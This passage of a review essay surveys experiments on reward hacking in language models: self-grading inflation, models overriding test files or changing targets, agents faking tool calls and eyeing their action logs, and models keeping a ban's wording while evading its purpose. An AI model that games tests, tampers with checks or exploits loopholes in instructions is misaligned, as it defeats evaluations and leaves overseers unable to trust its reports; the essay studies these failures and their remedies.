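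The results roughly fit the prediction. When Llama wrote summaries and its own grades set the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the version without self-grading. Its grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the overconfidence was there without any incentive. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the excess was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

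Africa and Ting call this wireheading because the models manipulated the measurement. One could equally call it gaming a very bad reward function, since the rule that reward equals the grade never changed. Turner's account explains the result as well as Cohen's does. Training made high grades more likely by rewarding them, which didn't require the models to know that reward existed. The experiment shows that training can make models behave like reward maximisers, but it can't show whether reward was their goal.

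### Penalties during training

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested penalties for tampering more directly. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Each model received one file containing the problem and another containing the test, and could rewrite both. Passing the test earned a reward of 1, even if the model had cheated.

Only two of the eight models trained this way learned to cheat. The researchers then trained the others to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After subsequent reinforcement learning, several of these models cheated, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 96% of problems, almost always by overriding the test. A smaller model, which had learned to cheat without any examples, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. This left the test intact but gave it false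 information, which is closer to input tampering.

The researchers tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. One was a penalty p, so that a solution that passed by cheating earned a reward of 1 − p instead of 1. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought the cheating rate below 20%, even though cheating still earned more than an honest failure, which earned 0. Larger penalties worked better. This may be because trying to solve a puzzle honestly has a higher expected reward than cheating when the model's probability of success, q, is greater than 1 − p. A penalty of 0.25 therefore favours honesty only on puzzles that the model can solve honestly more than 75% of the time, while a penalty of 0.75 favours it on any that the model can solve more than 25% of the time.

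The penalties also reduced the model's cheating on other programming problems, where it had not been penalised. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests before training, and in 38% after training without penalties. With penalties, the figure was as low as 15%, still higher than before training. Cheating on HumanEval meant writing the expected answers into the code, so the model had learned something broader than "don't edit this file".

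This is probably the best evidence that a trained model can learn a prohibition on tampering, but the conditions were favourable. Cheating always involved changing a file, so comparing the files before and after caught every case, and the model couldn't reach the program that made the comparison. The model also cheated so often that it was constantly penalised. None of this would hold for a rare and well-hidden form of tampering. The penalty detector that Uesato and colleagues tested in REALab had a loophole that the agent found.

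Telling the model during training not to change the tests reduced cheating even faster, but hurt its real performance. With the stricter wording, the share of puzzles it actually solved fell to zero. The best results came from removing the cheating examples before the model imitated them, after which it hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles.

Developers also combine penalties with isolation. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), developers training a coding model checked each submission in a separate environment, so that the model couldn't carry changes over to the program that scored it. A second model then looked for cheating in submissions that passed, and any hacks it caught earned no reward. The isolation prevents one kind of tampering without the model having to learn anything. The zero reward addresses what is left, mostly gaming, but only when the second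 model notices it.

### When there is no reward to hack

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is among those who object to how people now use the term "reward hacking". People apply it to a deployed coding assistant that deletes a failing test, although such a model normally receives no reward that could reinforce the deletion. Strictly, this is neither gaming nor tampering, since both are ways of getting reward, and "cheating" might be a better word.

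The usual term is defensible as shorthand for behaviour that a flawed reward reinforced in training, but cheating can have other causes. The models that Khalifa and colleagues trained picked up the tendency to cheat partly by imitating another model. A model might also delete a test because its instructions were unclear.

A commenter on Turner's post suggested drawing the causal chain from the model's actions, through the test results and the reward calculation, to the number in memory, and marking where the interference happens. In practice, interference almost always happens near the beginning of the chain, but people talk as if the model were aiming at the number in memory.

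Agents may cheat to raise a score even when the score isn't a reward. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) report that AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 while trying to improve their scores. Investigators read about 1,300 transcripts and found faked tool calls in about 7%. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in altering the record of their actions. This behavior goes beyond finding an unintended solution to a task, and it makes Turner's 2025 description of the evidence as almost pure specification gaming seem somewhat dated. But it doesn't show that the agents valued reward for its own sake.

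The dispute over words matters in practice because a penalty in the reward function can't deter a deployed model that receives no reward. The prohibition works on such a model only if the model learned it in training or follows an instruction not to tamper.

### Prohibitions in words

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured how well instructions keep agents from reading off-limits files. For each of 89 programming tasks, they put the solution and tests in a folder that the agent could open but wasn't supposed to. Software recorded any access to these files. Five models attempted the tasks under five sets of instructions, ranging from no warning to an explicit ban on reading the folder.

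*Reward Hacking*, a summary of the document Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, gives similar comparisons for tasks that a model can't complete honestly. The table shows how often some of the models cheated.

| Test | Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat | Told exactly what not to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted solutions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Planted solutions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
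| Impossible coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | – |
| Impossible coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | – |
| Impossible computer tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% | – |
| Impossible computer tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% | – |

Instructions usually reduced cheating, and in the planted-solution test specific instructions reduced it more than vague ones. But in two of the six rows, cheating was more common with a general instruction not to cheat. The rates for planted solutions are minimums, because the software could detect only the cheating that the researchers had planned for.

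Some models obeyed the wording of a ban but not its purpose. GLM-5.2, told not to read the contents of the folder, ran the programs in it and then observed that the instruction covered reading, not running. Claude Opus 5, warned in general terms about leaked information, looked up the method in the reference solution and reasoned that this was different from looking up the answer. Designers who write prohibitions into a reward function face the same problem when the wording doesn't quite cover a case.

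Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two other tests of cheating. On one, where a model can pass a task's checks only by breaking the specification, all four cheated on 78–100% of the tasks. On the other, none cheated on more than 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four in the planted-solution test and the least in the test with contradictory specifications. A low rate of one kind of cheating is therefore weak evidence about the rates of other kinds, including tampering.

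Ozer and Nti's experiment shows what can happen when a ban covers only tampering. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests. One test in each task contradicted the written specification, so an agent that followed the specification would fail it. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to change the test file, but also that the task would count as accepted when all the tests passed.

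Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in a combined 240 attempts. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600. In 27 of these cases, the agent edited the test file despite the ban, and in the other 440 it changed only its own program to satisfy the faulty test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of its 120 attempts and never edited the test file. The same model had never chosen a shortcut in a separate set of 200 hypothetical dilemmas.

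The experiment can't establish whether the ban made agents switch from tampering to gaming, because every agent received the ban. Without it, they might still have changed their own code instead of tampering. The experiment does show that a model can follow a rule against tampering almost perfectly and still defeat the purpose of the test.

Some models cheated much less when told that a human auditor would review every change, while others cheated just as often. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without this notice and in 26 of 60 with it. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time, with or without the notice.

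Telling the models how to handle the conflict was the most effective measure. In another 280 attempts, Ozer and Nti told all seven models that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that they should leave such a test failing and report it. None cheated. The five that had cheated before had done so in 88% of the comparable attempts. Much of the earlier cheating may therefore have occurred because the models were given two goals in an instruction that didn't rank them. But Ozer and Nti knew about the conflict because they had created it. Roth and colleagues regard the vague warning as the most realistic of their instructions, since a designer usually doesn't know in advance which loophole an agent will find.
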